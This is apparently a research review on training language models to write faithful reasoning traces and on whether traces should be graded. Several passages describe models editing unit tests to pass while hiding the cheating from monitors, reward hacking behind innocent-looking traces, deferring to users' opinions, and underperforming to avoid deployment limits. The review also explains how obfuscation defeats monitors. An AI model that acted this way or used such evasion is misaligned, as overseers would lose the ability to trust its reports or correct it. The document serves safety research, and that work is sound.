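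The high scores for news may be weak evidence that the explanations helped readers predict the summaries. The prompt required abstract explanations, so they contained units such as "the key event" and "relevant quotes". Almost any news summary includes the key event, and a reader would expect it without an explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues didn't measure what readers could predict without one.

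The medical test is also limited because the new patients must have every detail the trace cites. If a trace cites only the sneezing, the new patients may have been ill for just three days. If the model relied on the duration, it will often not refer them, which reveals the mistake. But if a trace lists all three details, every new patient has all three, and the test can't show which of them the model used. Training on precision alone would therefore favour traces that list everything, although their generality would fall.

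### Explanations written after the output

In the human evaluation, explanations that the model wrote after its output were at least as precise as traces. These explanations can't have influenced the output, so their precision can only come from describing how the model tends to respond. A trace can be precise for the same reason, so a high precision score doesn't show that the model used it. Chen and colleagues also found little difference between the two kinds of explanation on questions with two answers.

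The order made more difference in a larger evaluation in which GPT-4 Turbo replaced the annotators. Traces were more precise for news with all three models tested (0.93 against 0.84 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), while explanations written afterwards were more precise for medical advice (0.66 against 0.48). The medical prompts may have contributed to the lower precision of traces there. The model was told to include several next steps in a trace and then keep its advice concise, but when the advice came first, it was told to put several steps in the advice itself. A trace could therefore lose precision just because the concise advice left out steps that the trace had included.

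Low precision also doesn't prove that a trace was unfaithful. Limpijankit and colleagues describe someone who gets chest pain during exercise. A model might advise this person to warm up and exercise less hard. If the person also mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model might advise stopping the supplement instead. The model may write a new trace for each message, and each trace may accurately describe how it reached its advice. A reader who saw only the first trace would still predict the second reply badly.

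### Training a model to be predictable from its trace

Chen and colleagues had proposed using the predictor's score as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, developed a method for doing this, which they abbreviate to CST. It repeats these steps over several rounds:

1. Create two versions of each question. In the experiments with planted cues, one version contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the other doesn't. In the experiments with general changes, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
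2. Have the model answer both versions. With general changes, it writes 16 traces for the original question instead of one.
3. Give the original question, its trace and its answer to a second model, the simulator, which predicts the answer to the other version. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the trace, to show whether the trace helped or misled it.
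4. If the model produced no faithful trace, have an untrained copy of it rewrite one. For a planted cue, the new trace states openly that the cue influenced the answer. The copy gets up to ten attempts to write a trace from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to write the faithful traces and avoid the unfaithful ones.

The training step minimizes the loss

L = −R log p(z⁺, o⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(z⁻, o⁻ | x) + ε)

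Here z⁺ and o⁺ are a faithful trace and its answer, z⁻ and o⁻ are an unfaithful pair, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. R, the weight of the example, is 5 when the trace changed whether the reader's prediction was correct, so training concentrates on those traces.

The loss contains no preference for ignoring cues. A model can go on deferring to professors, provided that its trace makes this clear.

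### Large gains for planted cues

For planted cues, Hase and Potts score the simulator as a monitor that has to detect when a cue changed the answer:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of other answers correctly cleared)

A monitor that correctly identifies 80% of the influenced answers and 95% of the others scores 87%, while one that never reports influence scores 0.

They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b separately on each of four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. Predictions made without the trace barely improved, so the gain came from the new traces. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the monitor detected rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

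In one prompt, the user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the donut her husband was saving for breakfast, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model called the act minor and answered no without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it wrote in its trace that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, but then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no. From this trace, the simulator can predict that the model would answer yes if the user's opinion were missing.

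The rewritten traces may have taught the model a formula of giving one answer and then deferring to the cue, but the low rate of false alarms shows that it doesn't use the formula indiscriminately. Hase and Potts also found that cues changed the answers of large enough models about as often after training as before, so most of the improvement seems to come from disclosing the influence rather than removing it. A larger weight R could have made models follow cues more often, because the examples with extra weight are mostly ones in which the model followed a cue.

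Asking a model to be faithful worked much less well than CST. Hase and Potts gave Qwen3-235B several instructions, including Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. The best prompt, which described the test, raised G-mean by 11 points, while CST raised it by 36. Instructions hardly change gpt-oss-120b's reasoning style, so they increased its amount of reasoning instead, which had little effect.

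They also compared CST with pure reinforcement learning, which sampled eight traces per question and did no rewriting. CST reached a G-mean of 78% after two hours of training, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours and did worse on cues that the model hadn't seen in training. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while CST left the length almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce disclosures that the model happens to write, which are rare at first, whereas CST's rewriting step supplies one for nearly every planted cue.

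CST largely failed when cues argued against an option instead of for one. Training on such cues raised G-mean only from 53% to 57%.

### Small gains for general changes

General changes are closer to what a patient might want to know, such as how the advice would differ if the symptoms were recent. For these changes, CST raised the simulator's accuracy by at most about 2 points. Some of that gain didn't come from the trace, because the simulator also improved when it saw only the answer. The trace's contribution rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the logic questions and from 1.5 to 3 points on one of the two sets of ethics questions. On the other ethics questions and the legal ones, the model's answers became more consistent, but its traces didn't become more informative. Results on a broad set of exam questions didn't improve.

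Another of Hase and Potts's experiments suggests why. They moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the trained model had to guess which kind of cue to discuss and describe how it would respond. If its trace covered a comment marking one option as correct and the changed question contained a professor's opinion instead, the trace didn't help the simulator. A trace can't usefully cover every possible change, and the model can learn little from training on changes it can't predict.

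Rewriting was also harder for general changes than for cues. When a cue has changed the answer, the copy that rewrites the trace only has to say that the cue influenced it. For a general change, the copy has to find a principle that fits both answers, and it succeeded at most 70–80% of the time.

### What free text would require

Every question in these experiments had two options and a single-token answer, so the simulator's prediction was either right or wrong. To train on medical advice, a researcher would first have to decide what the simulator should predict.

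Karvonen and colleagues offer a workable format that turns free-form behaviour into claims such as "renaming these parameters would change how the model describes this function". A claim counts as true if the edit meets their 50-point threshold and false if the edit moves the behaviour's rate by at most 15 points. They discard the cases in between. In the patient example, a claim could be that shortening the symptoms to three days would remove the referral.

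A reward could also use the rates directly. The reader would predict how often the referral appears after an edit, first without the trace and then with it:

reward = (prediction without trace − actual rate)² − (prediction with trace − actual rate)²

Suppose the model refers 15% of patients whose symptoms have lasted three days, and a reader who sees only the original message and reply predicts 60%. Two traces that look equally good to a judge would then earn different rewards. One that names the duration as the deciding factor might lower the prediction to 20%, for a reward of about +0.20, while one that names the sneezing might raise it to 80%, for a reward of about −0.22.

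Such a reward would have two advantages over rewards based on the probability of a text. Copying the reply into the trace would not increase the reward, because the reader has already seen the reply when making the first prediction. The reward would also encourage the model to disclose an influence that affects every response. If the friend's remark about acupuncture always leads the model to recommend it, a trace that mentions this helps the reader predict what happens when the remark is missing.

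This would take considerable compute. With 30 replies per prompt, the number Karvonen and colleagues used, four edits would require 120 extra replies, although all 16 traces in a GRPO group could share them because they answer the same prompt. The researcher would also have to repeat the measurements as training changed the model's behaviour.

The choice of edits would affect what the model learns. If a researcher edited only the details that a trace cites, the model could learn to pass the test by citing very little. Editing other details would expose omissions, but Hase and Potts's experiment suggests that the changes must be ones the model could reasonably foresee. It could probably foresee the removal of a symptom or the friend's remark, but not the invention of a new illness.

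Some traces contain nothing that would help a reader predict the response. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the first fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. In 27 of the 30, the model planned the geopolitics in its trace without mentioning how to portray Wilson. When the researchers replaced his name with a fictional one, the peace-seeking version appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. Someone would have to run this experiment before a rewriter could add to the trace that the model's knowledge of the real Wilson overrode the request.

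How much an explanation helps prediction also depends on the reader's ability. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour by imitating reports of such experiments. The resulting explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. They improved the predictions of weak readers but worsened those of strong readers, which had already predicted well from the conversation alone. A training reward based on a weak reader's predictions could therefore reinforce explanations that would mislead a stronger reader.

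### Letting several models finish the reasoning

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, test a trace without changing the question. Their method, REMUL, cuts the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each opening to three models, the listeners. Each listener sees the question and the opening, continues the reasoning and gives an answer. The reward counts how often a listener reaches the answer that the original model gave:

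R = number of matching answers, out of 3 listeners × 3 openings

If one listener agrees after the first quarter, two after half and all three after three quarters, the reward is 6 out of 9. The answer doesn't have to be correct. GRPO then reinforces the traces that the listeners follow most reliably.

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 reasoning problems and tested it on four other sets of logic puzzles and deduction problems. The listeners were Qwen3-14B itself and two models from other developers. The table gives averages over the four. Hint disclosure is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the model gave the hint as the reason. The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its trace to answer correctly:

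| Training | Accuracy | Hint disclosure | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 |
| Reward for disclosing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 |
| Full REMUL method | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 |

The listener reward made the model disclose hints more often and depend more on its trace, but accuracy fell by about 3 points. Adding a correctness reward, which should have prevented this drop, left both accuracy and hint disclosure below their starting values. The matching part of the combined reward rose more slowly than when used alone, and the correctness part stopped improving.

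The full method therefore trains the two separately. After reinforcement learning with the listener reward, it fine-tunes a small set of additional weights to produce the correct answer, without training the trace. This restored accuracy but lost some of the gain in faithfulness. That fits Zhou and colleagues' warning that teaching a model the right answer after a wrong trace weakens the link between trace and answer.

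The 2.5-point gain in disclosure is small, and a list of key phrases determined whether a trace disclosed the hint. One test set had only 120 questions, and the measure counts only those where the hint changed the answer. If the hint changed 40 answers, one more disclosure would raise the score by 2.5 points. The 2.8-point gain on a set of 3,259 puzzles is more convincing. Results were similar for a second model, Phi-4, and the trained Qwen model followed mistakes planted in its trace more often.

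The reward for disclosing hints raised disclosure far more than REMUL did, but the model then depended on its trace less than before, so it helps to have more than one measure.

The listeners needed to be different models. With three copies of Qwen3-14B as listeners, accuracy hardly changed but most of the gain in disclosure disappeared. With one randomly chosen listener, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model on both test sets examined. Three different models are less likely than a single listener to reach the same answer by luck or to share the original model's habits.

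### The same answer to an essay question

REMUL checks whether two answers are the same option. Two essays on the same question will almost never be identical, so a free-text version needs a looser test of agreement. For the patient, it could check whether the listener also recommends a specialist. For an essay, a judge could check whether the listener defends the same thesis with the same main arguments.

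A loose test makes agreement easier to reach by chance. Most capable models would send a patient with three months of symptoms to a specialist, whatever the trace contained. If eight of nine listener replies recommend a specialist when the listener sees part of the trace, and seven of nine do when it sees only the prompt, the trace should get credit for one reply. The REMUL reward has no prompt-only baseline, so it would give credit for all eight.

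A strict test has the opposite problem. If listeners must reproduce the thesis, the order of the arguments and the examples, the opening of the trace has to contain a detailed outline. Training would then favour traces that give the essay's plan first and the reasons for choosing it later or not at all. Even on questions with fixed answers, a trace could earn the full reward by stating its answer in the first line. The higher truncation scores suggest that Qwen3-14B didn't learn this shortcut, since the rest of the trace would be unnecessary if it opened with the answer.

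### Following a route the model did not take

Sivakumaran and colleagues define a faithful trace as one that leads a listener to the same conclusion, so the measure is accurate by definition. It can be wrong under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because a trace that other models can follow may still misdescribe how the original model reached its answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 illustrates the difference. The explanation described carrying the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues found that the model did not add the numbers that way. A listener that followed the explanation would still get 95, so it would have earned the full reward as a reasoning trace.

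Listeners also see the prompt, so they can agree with the original model for a reason that the trace omits. If the friend's remark sways the original model towards acupuncture, it may sway the listeners too. They would then give the same advice after reading a trace that discusses only the symptoms, and the reward would reinforce the omission. Removing the remark from the listeners' copy of the prompt would test for this. If they stopped recommending acupuncture, the trace alone had not been enough to produce their agreement.

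A faithful trace can also be hard to follow. Suppose the model recognizes a pattern of symptoms from its training and writes only that the case "looks like sinusitis". That could be an accurate report, but listeners that don't recognize the pattern would reach other conclusions. The reward would favour a fuller medical argument, even if the model added it to help them and never used it.

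## Should the reasoning itself be rewarded at all?

A model that earns reward when listeners follow its reasoning may start writing for the listeners. Some researchers similarly object to any reward on traces, because they think traces are informative when nobody grades them and that grading teaches the model to write what the grader likes. Others reply that traces become less informative under ordinary training too, so developers should deliberately train the link between trace and behaviour.

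### The case for leaving traces alone

A model rewarded only for outcomes gains nothing by hiding its intentions from someone who reads the trace. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that the trace then tends to be readable because models learn from human text, so the thoughts that help them most are likely to be in ordinary language. If a coding agent writes "let me try to skip some of the unit tests", code that skips the tests becomes more probable than a real fix. When that shortcut earns a reward, training reinforces both the shortcut and the statement of intent.

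OpenAI researchers found such statements useful while training a frontier model. They used GPT-4o to look for two shortcuts that had spread to nearly every coding task. It caught 95% of cases when given the reasoning traces, and 60% when given only the agent's actions and outputs.

The researchers then made a monitor's verdict part of the reward. A less advanced agent had to repair code until it passed a set of tests. It could edit the tests, though its instructions forbade it. A solution counted as cheating if it passed but failed once the researchers undid the agent's edits to the tests. When they rewarded the agent only for passing, it cheated more and more, and a monitor that read only its traces eventually caught nearly every case. In the second version, the agent earned the reward only if its code passed and its trace didn't trigger the monitor.

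At first this helped. The agent wrote more real solutions and cheated no more than before. By the end it still cheated less than the first agent, but at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In its traces, the agent discussed sensible ways to fix the code, and then it rewrote a test.

The reward itself explains much of this:

expected reward = P(code passes the tests) × P(monitor does not object)

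These invented numbers describe a hard task:

| What the agent does | Passes the tests | Escapes the monitor | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a real fix | 30% | 98% | 0.29 |
| Cheats openly | 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Cheats silently | 100% | 95% | 0.95 |

The monitor removes the reward for open cheating, but silent cheating still receives three times as much reward as honest work. Silent cheating is rare at the start, so training has few examples of it to reinforce, which may be why the problem appeared late.

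The same argument applies to advice. Suppose a preference model gives higher scores to replies that agree with the user, and the trace behind the reply to the patient includes a sentence stating that recommending acupuncture will please them. Training against a judge that penalizes this sentence can remove it without changing the recommendation. Undoing the edits to the tests exposed the coding agent, but advice has no equivalent check. With a dependable measure of cheating, Baker and colleagues point out, developers could stop training before the hiding begins. Without one, Baker and colleagues think it may be safer to leave traces ungraded and accept a somewhat less capable model, a tradeoff they call the monitorability tax.

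### Google's accidental penalty

Google saw the same effect by accident. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

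A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, makes the 61% easier to interpret. It refers to how often words related to hacking appeared in the traces. Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common over the same period. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end:

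| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Hacks mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |

By this estimate, the number of openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would come from traces that mentioned hacking more briefly or in different words. A monitor could still have found nearly two thirds of the hacks by reading the traces, but a developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

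In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the traces, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so penalizing the traces very probably changed what the model wrote. It is less clear whether the penalty on traces also caused the extra hacking, because Baker and colleagues' first agent cheated more as training went on without any such penalty.

OpenAI has also graded reasoning traces by accident, apparently with less harm. It investigated the affected models and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this, and its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

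*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a reason why some grades do more damage than others. It classifies pairs of rewards, one on the trace and one on the output, by how they interact. In experiments on two tasks, planting a backdoor in code and tracking a series of coin flips, the classification predicted which pairs made the traces harder to monitor. For example, a reward for writing down the coin's state after every flip should be harmless, because doing so also helps the model get the final state right. A penalty for mentioning backdoors in the trace conflicts with an output reward for planting them, because the model can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by planting one without mentioning it.

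In open-ended tasks, it is hard to avoid trace rewards that conflict with the preference model, because developers may not know all of its flaws. If they did, they would probably fix the flaws instead. But if nobody knows that the preference model favours flattery, nobody can foresee that a penalty for discussing flattery will lead the model to flatter without mentioning it in the trace.

### The case for training the link

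Leaving traces ungraded keeps them useful for monitoring only if the rest of training does too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The November study tracked two quantities. One is how well a model performs without a trace, since a model that can do a task without one has less need to write down its plans. The other is controllability, the model's ability to write its trace as instructed, which it might also use to mislead a monitor.

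Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, which predict text better, reasoned better without a trace. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. None of these changes involves grading a trace. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to perform better without a trace. The UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar trend from its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

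Both of OpenAI's quantities are proxies, which the study itself calls imperfect. A model that could do without its trace may still write an honest one. Controllability was also very low until recently. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and none of them followed instructions about its trace more than 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, and still failed. More direct measurements are less worrying, at least in small models. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, monitorability rose early in training and then lost only part of that gain. The first proxy also matters less for simple advice, which models could already give without a trace.

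Reinforcement learning can also produce misleading traces when the reward doesn't include a monitor. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned during training to exploit flaws in their coding tasks. When training included a penalty for drifting away from the original model, as GRPO usually does, the models still cheated, but their traces described honest attempts at the problem.

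The penalty may have worked as a hidden grade on the trace. It grows with the logarithm of how much more probable training has made a piece of text, and it covers the trace as well as the output. If the original model announces a plan to cheat with probability 0.001 and the trained model does so with probability 0.5, the announcement adds log 500, or about 6.2, to the quantity that training penalizes. The cheating code also adds to that quantity, but it earns a reward. The announcement may earn none if the model can cheat without it.

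Baker and colleagues list other ways training might indirectly shape traces. Penalties for length may push reasoning out of the text. Rules meant for outputs can affect traces too, because the same weights produce both. Fixing only the flaws that a monitor finds may leave the shortcuts that models take without mentioning them in their traces. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider monitorability in all their decisions, including those that don't directly concern traces.

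If traces are under such pressures anyway, a deliberate reward could counteract them. The mutual information reward is the main candidate, because it forbids no content and requires no monitor. Admitting a plan to cheat raises this reward if only some of the model's responses cheat, because the admission helps predict which ones do. Under a monitor, the same admission lowers the reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes using the mutual information reward in a separate stage of training, which helped repair models whose traces had become less informative through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

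Baker and colleagues suggest that measures of whether the trace affects the output might one day serve as training rewards. But a reward can fail even if it doesn't forbid any kind of reasoning. In image-reading models, for example, a reward for agreement between trace and answer led towards shortcuts. Even when the grader is a formula, with no preferences to flatter, a model can exploit loopholes, such as by copying the output into the trace.

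### Rewarding a separate report

A compromise is to reward the model for reporting honestly on its output, without rewarding or penalizing the trace. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such a method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers the user, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

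A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another for the admission, so it has no incentive to hide the cheating to protect the answer's reward.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke scheming, hacking, hallucination and broken instructions. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure seems to be a share of all responses, including those that broke no instruction, so the rate of failed confessions among responses that did break one depends on how common they were. It would be 11% if the model broke an instruction in 40% of responses, and 44% if it did so in 10%.

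In one creative writing task, the user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it wrote that the letter described the sport as asked but did not keep to the word counts.

This came from an experiment in which both rewards came from a weak judge that was bad at counting. As the model learned to fool the judge with its labels, the judge became worse at noticing when letters broke their word limits. The model's confessions improved during the same training, until they reported nearly every failure.

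Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the same judge could be easy to fool in one role and not in the other. Their argument comes down to a comparison. Honesty earns more when

P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

A judge that can't count every sentence in a letter can probably still check the one sentence that a confession identifies. If the judge accepts 90% of true admissions but also 50% of false denials, a model still earns more reward on average by admitting a failure than by denying it.

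Their follow-up compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to identify the failure clearly instead of expressing doubt about whether one had occurred. The exception was a test in which models had a motive to do badly, because a score above 50% would stop their deployment. Trained models often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out that they had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

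### Can a judge check the report?

OpenAI's judge doesn't need labels showing whether the model followed its instructions, so developers could use confessions on tasks without an answer key. But the judge still needs something to check the confession against. If a confession admits that the patient's reply omitted warning signs, the judge can read the reply and confirm this.

An admission that the friend's remark led to the acupuncture recommendation is different because, as with traces, the text alone doesn't show what caused the recommendation. A judge might accept the admission and the denial equally often, say 90% of the time each, and the reward would then favour neither. A model that wasn't influenced by the remark could also earn the reward by falsely claiming that it was.

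The judge may even reward leaving the remark out. Suppose it catches that omission only 1% of the time, but wrongly penalises a true account of the remark's influence 5% of the time. Confessing only to a few trivial faults is then less likely to be penalised. OpenAI expects the reward to favour honesty because a true account is usually easier to write than a convincing invention, but a misleading account such as "I based this on your symptoms" is also very easy to write.

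The model may also be unable to report what influenced it. According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were unclear or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. Macar and colleagues observed that a hint can bias many small steps of the reasoning, in which case there may be no single act to confess. Barak and colleagues tested whether a monitor could use confessions to detect that hints and biases had influenced an answer, and in many cases it did worse than a monitor that read the trace. They also warn that a fixed confession format can miss problems nobody thought to ask about, which a trace might reveal.

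Confessions are therefore better suited to reporting what the model did than why it did it, as the test with the deployment limit also suggests. Unlike traces, though, they worked even when the model had written no reasoning before its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a middle way, which is to ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the reasoning the model writes before replying. This improved monitoring without rewarding the original trace.

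A researcher could make confessions about influence checkable by adapting Ferreira and colleagues' correction and showing the judge how the replies change when the friend's remark is removed. The judge could then recognize a false denial, even though the advice itself has no answer key. Hao and colleagues' Thought Injection would also be a good test for a model trained to confess, because the experimenters know which reason the confession should give.

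### What would settle the dispute

Researchers who oppose every reward on traces have to explain why OpenAI's accidental grading did so little visible damage, and why the mutual information reward made a monitor more accurate on harmful requests. They could answer that the training was too short, since the monitor penalty also helped at first. They also have to explain why some models cheated while producing innocent-looking traces even when the reward didn't include a monitor.

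Supporters of training the link have to explain why their reward would not eventually have the same result as Google's penalty. Their best answer is that their reward, unlike the penalty, doesn't punish disclosure. They also need to show that ungraded traces are getting worse, which they can't do with proxies.

One experiment could test both claims on advice. A researcher would add a known flaw to a preference model, a small bonus for replies that recommend whatever the user's friend suggested, and train copies of one model in three ways. Removing the friend's remark and sampling new replies would show how often it changed the advice. A fresh monitor would then measure how often the traces hid this influence. The two sides predict different results:

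| Reward on the trace | If any grade corrupts traces | If ordinary training degrades them |
|---|---|---|
| None | hidden influence stays rare | hidden influence becomes common |
| Mutual information | becomes common, perhaps after an early improvement | stays rare |
| Penalty from a monitor | becomes common | becomes common |

The bonus would have to be small enough that only some replies follow the friend, or the mutual information reward could not encourage disclosure. Training would also have to continue well past the first improvement, and each kind of run would have to be repeated several times. Repeating the experiment with a stronger base model would test OpenAI's prediction that ungraded traces become less informative as models improve. A fourth group, trained to confess but with no reward on its traces, would show whether the reports still reveal the friend's influence after the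 traces stop doing so.

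## Does a reward that works on one kind of task work on another?

Researchers have tested most rewards for faithful reasoning on questions with fixed answers. Those results might carry over to advice or stories in three ways. In model transfer, a model trained on exam questions writes more faithful traces when it advises a patient, without further training. In recipe transfer, the same reward works when researchers use it to train a model on advice, which might happen even if model transfer fails. Measuring either one requires score transfer, which means that a score has the same meaning on advice as on exam questions.

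### Training on one task and testing on another

The table covers six methods. CST rewards traces that let a second model predict answers to changed questions. The mutual information reward favours traces that make the model's own output more predictable, and FaithRL (here Gui and colleagues' method) favours steps that rely on the necessary facts. "Learning only from the trace" restricts which tokens shape the update. REMUL rewards traces that other models can follow to the same answer, and CRoS rewards traces whose answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. In each row, the test task differs from the training task:

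| Method | Training task | Test task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | Exam questions with planted cues | Science, ethics and medical questions with planted cues | Detection of the cue's influence | +35, +28 and +47 points (+28 on the training task) |
| CST | Questions with planted cues | Questions with general changes, and the reverse | Prediction of the model's answers | No transfer seen |
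| Mutual information reward | Graduate-level science questions | Broad exam questions and competition mathematics | Share of lost monitorability recovered | 42% and 24% (56% on science) |
| FaithRL | Questions about several documents | School and competition mathematics | Share of supported steps | +6.5 points (+31.1 on the training task) |
| Learning only from the trace | Mathematics without hints | Mathematics with wrong hints | Hint visible in the trace | About 90%, while ordinary training made hints less visible |
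| REMUL | Five reasoning tasks | Logic questions | Hint disclosure | +1.6 points (−1.7 after training on logic questions) |
| CRoS | Two kinds of puzzle | 27 sets of problems | Hint disclosure | 34.0% (20.2% for the best alternative) |

CST has the largest gains. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, on exam questions with planted cues, then tested it on school science questions, forum posts asking readers to judge the writer's behaviour, and medical board exam questions. On the medical questions, G-mean rose from 0.25 to 0.72. G-mean is the square root of the product of the monitor's catch rate and another share that can't exceed 1, so the catch rate is at least G-mean squared. After training, the monitor caught at least 52% of influenced answers on medical questions, 40% on forum posts and 81% on science questions.

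The habit of disclosing a cue can therefore spread to subjects on which people seek advice, and it also spreads to new cues. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, G-mean reached 81% on six kinds of cue that the model had not trained on, compared with about 67% for pure reinforcement learning. But every question still had two options and a planted cue. Hase and Potts saw no transfer from cues to general changes in the question, or the reverse. This is probably because a model can learn a statement that it can reuse across cues, such as that it is deferring to the user's opinion, but that statement doesn't help a reader predict what happens when "most" becomes "least" in a question.

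The percentages for the mutual information reward need more care. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its traces on science questions, which made the traces less informative, and then trained it with the reward. A judge scored traces from 0 to 4 for how completely they covered the reasoning and for how readable they were. The geometric mean of the two scores gives these results:

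| Test questions | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Points recovered | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Broad exams (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 0.04 | 42% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 0.06 | 24% |

Mathematics regained more points than the broad exams, which had lost very little, although transfer looks weakest in mathematics when measured by percentage. All three changes are small on a four-point scale. A reward for longer traces was competitive in this experiment, so the recovered points may mostly reflect traces getting longer again. The judge scored only how the traces read, so the test doesn't show whether faithfulness transferred.

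Gui and colleagues' two figures are not directly comparable. The 31.1 points are a rise during training, from 51.4% to 82.5%, in the share of steps that relied on the necessary documents, while the 6.5 points are the lead over a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The measures also differ, because mathematics problems come without documents. A language model instead compared each sentence with a worked solution, so a correct but unusual solution could score badly.

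On one set of mathematics problems, FaithRL scored 68.3% for supported steps in correct answers, compared with 52.3% for ordinary GRPO. But FaithRL also solved 14.6 percentage points more of these problems. If the scores are shares of all steps, not just those in correct answers, much of the difference could come from the extra correct answers. The evidence of transfer to other questions about documents is clearer, at least for the answers. On HotpotQA, which was not used in training, FaithRL's Llama model answered 11.4% of questions wrongly, compared with 22.9% for ordinary GRPO.

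*Faithfulness as Information Flow* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, then tested it on 1,000 new math problems with wrong hints, which were absent from training. The model that learned only from the trace followed the hints about as often as the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But its traces kept revealing the hints, while ordinary training made the model increasingly likely to follow them without revealing them in its trace.

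The figure of about 90% in the table counts implicit signs of the hint. In the same researchers' arithmetic experiment, a trace could show such a sign just by containing the hint's value. If they used the same rule here, a trace that ended with the wrong answer would count even if it never credited the hint. The rate of explicit acknowledgement is better evidence, and it stayed stable with their method but fell under ordinary training.

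Training on the test task doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning more faithful than training on a mix of tasks. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained one model with REMUL on five varied reasoning tasks and another on FOLIO, a set of logic questions. On new FOLIO questions, the FOLIO-trained model was more accurate (83.0% compared with 77.3%) but disclosed hints less often (61.3% compared with 64.6%). Its truncation score, which is higher when a model's answer depends on more of its trace, was 0.292, compared with 0.332 for the model trained on five tasks and 0.284 for the untrained model.

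The researchers take this as a reason to train on varied data. That is plausible, but the drop in disclosure below the untrained model's 63.0% is weak evidence because the test had only 202 questions. If a hint changed 60 of the answers, one answer would account for the whole drop. On their most story-like test, 250 murder mysteries, REMUL trained on the varied tasks raised hint disclosure from 76.4% to 79.5%, but the truncation score fell slightly, from 0.332 to 0.325.

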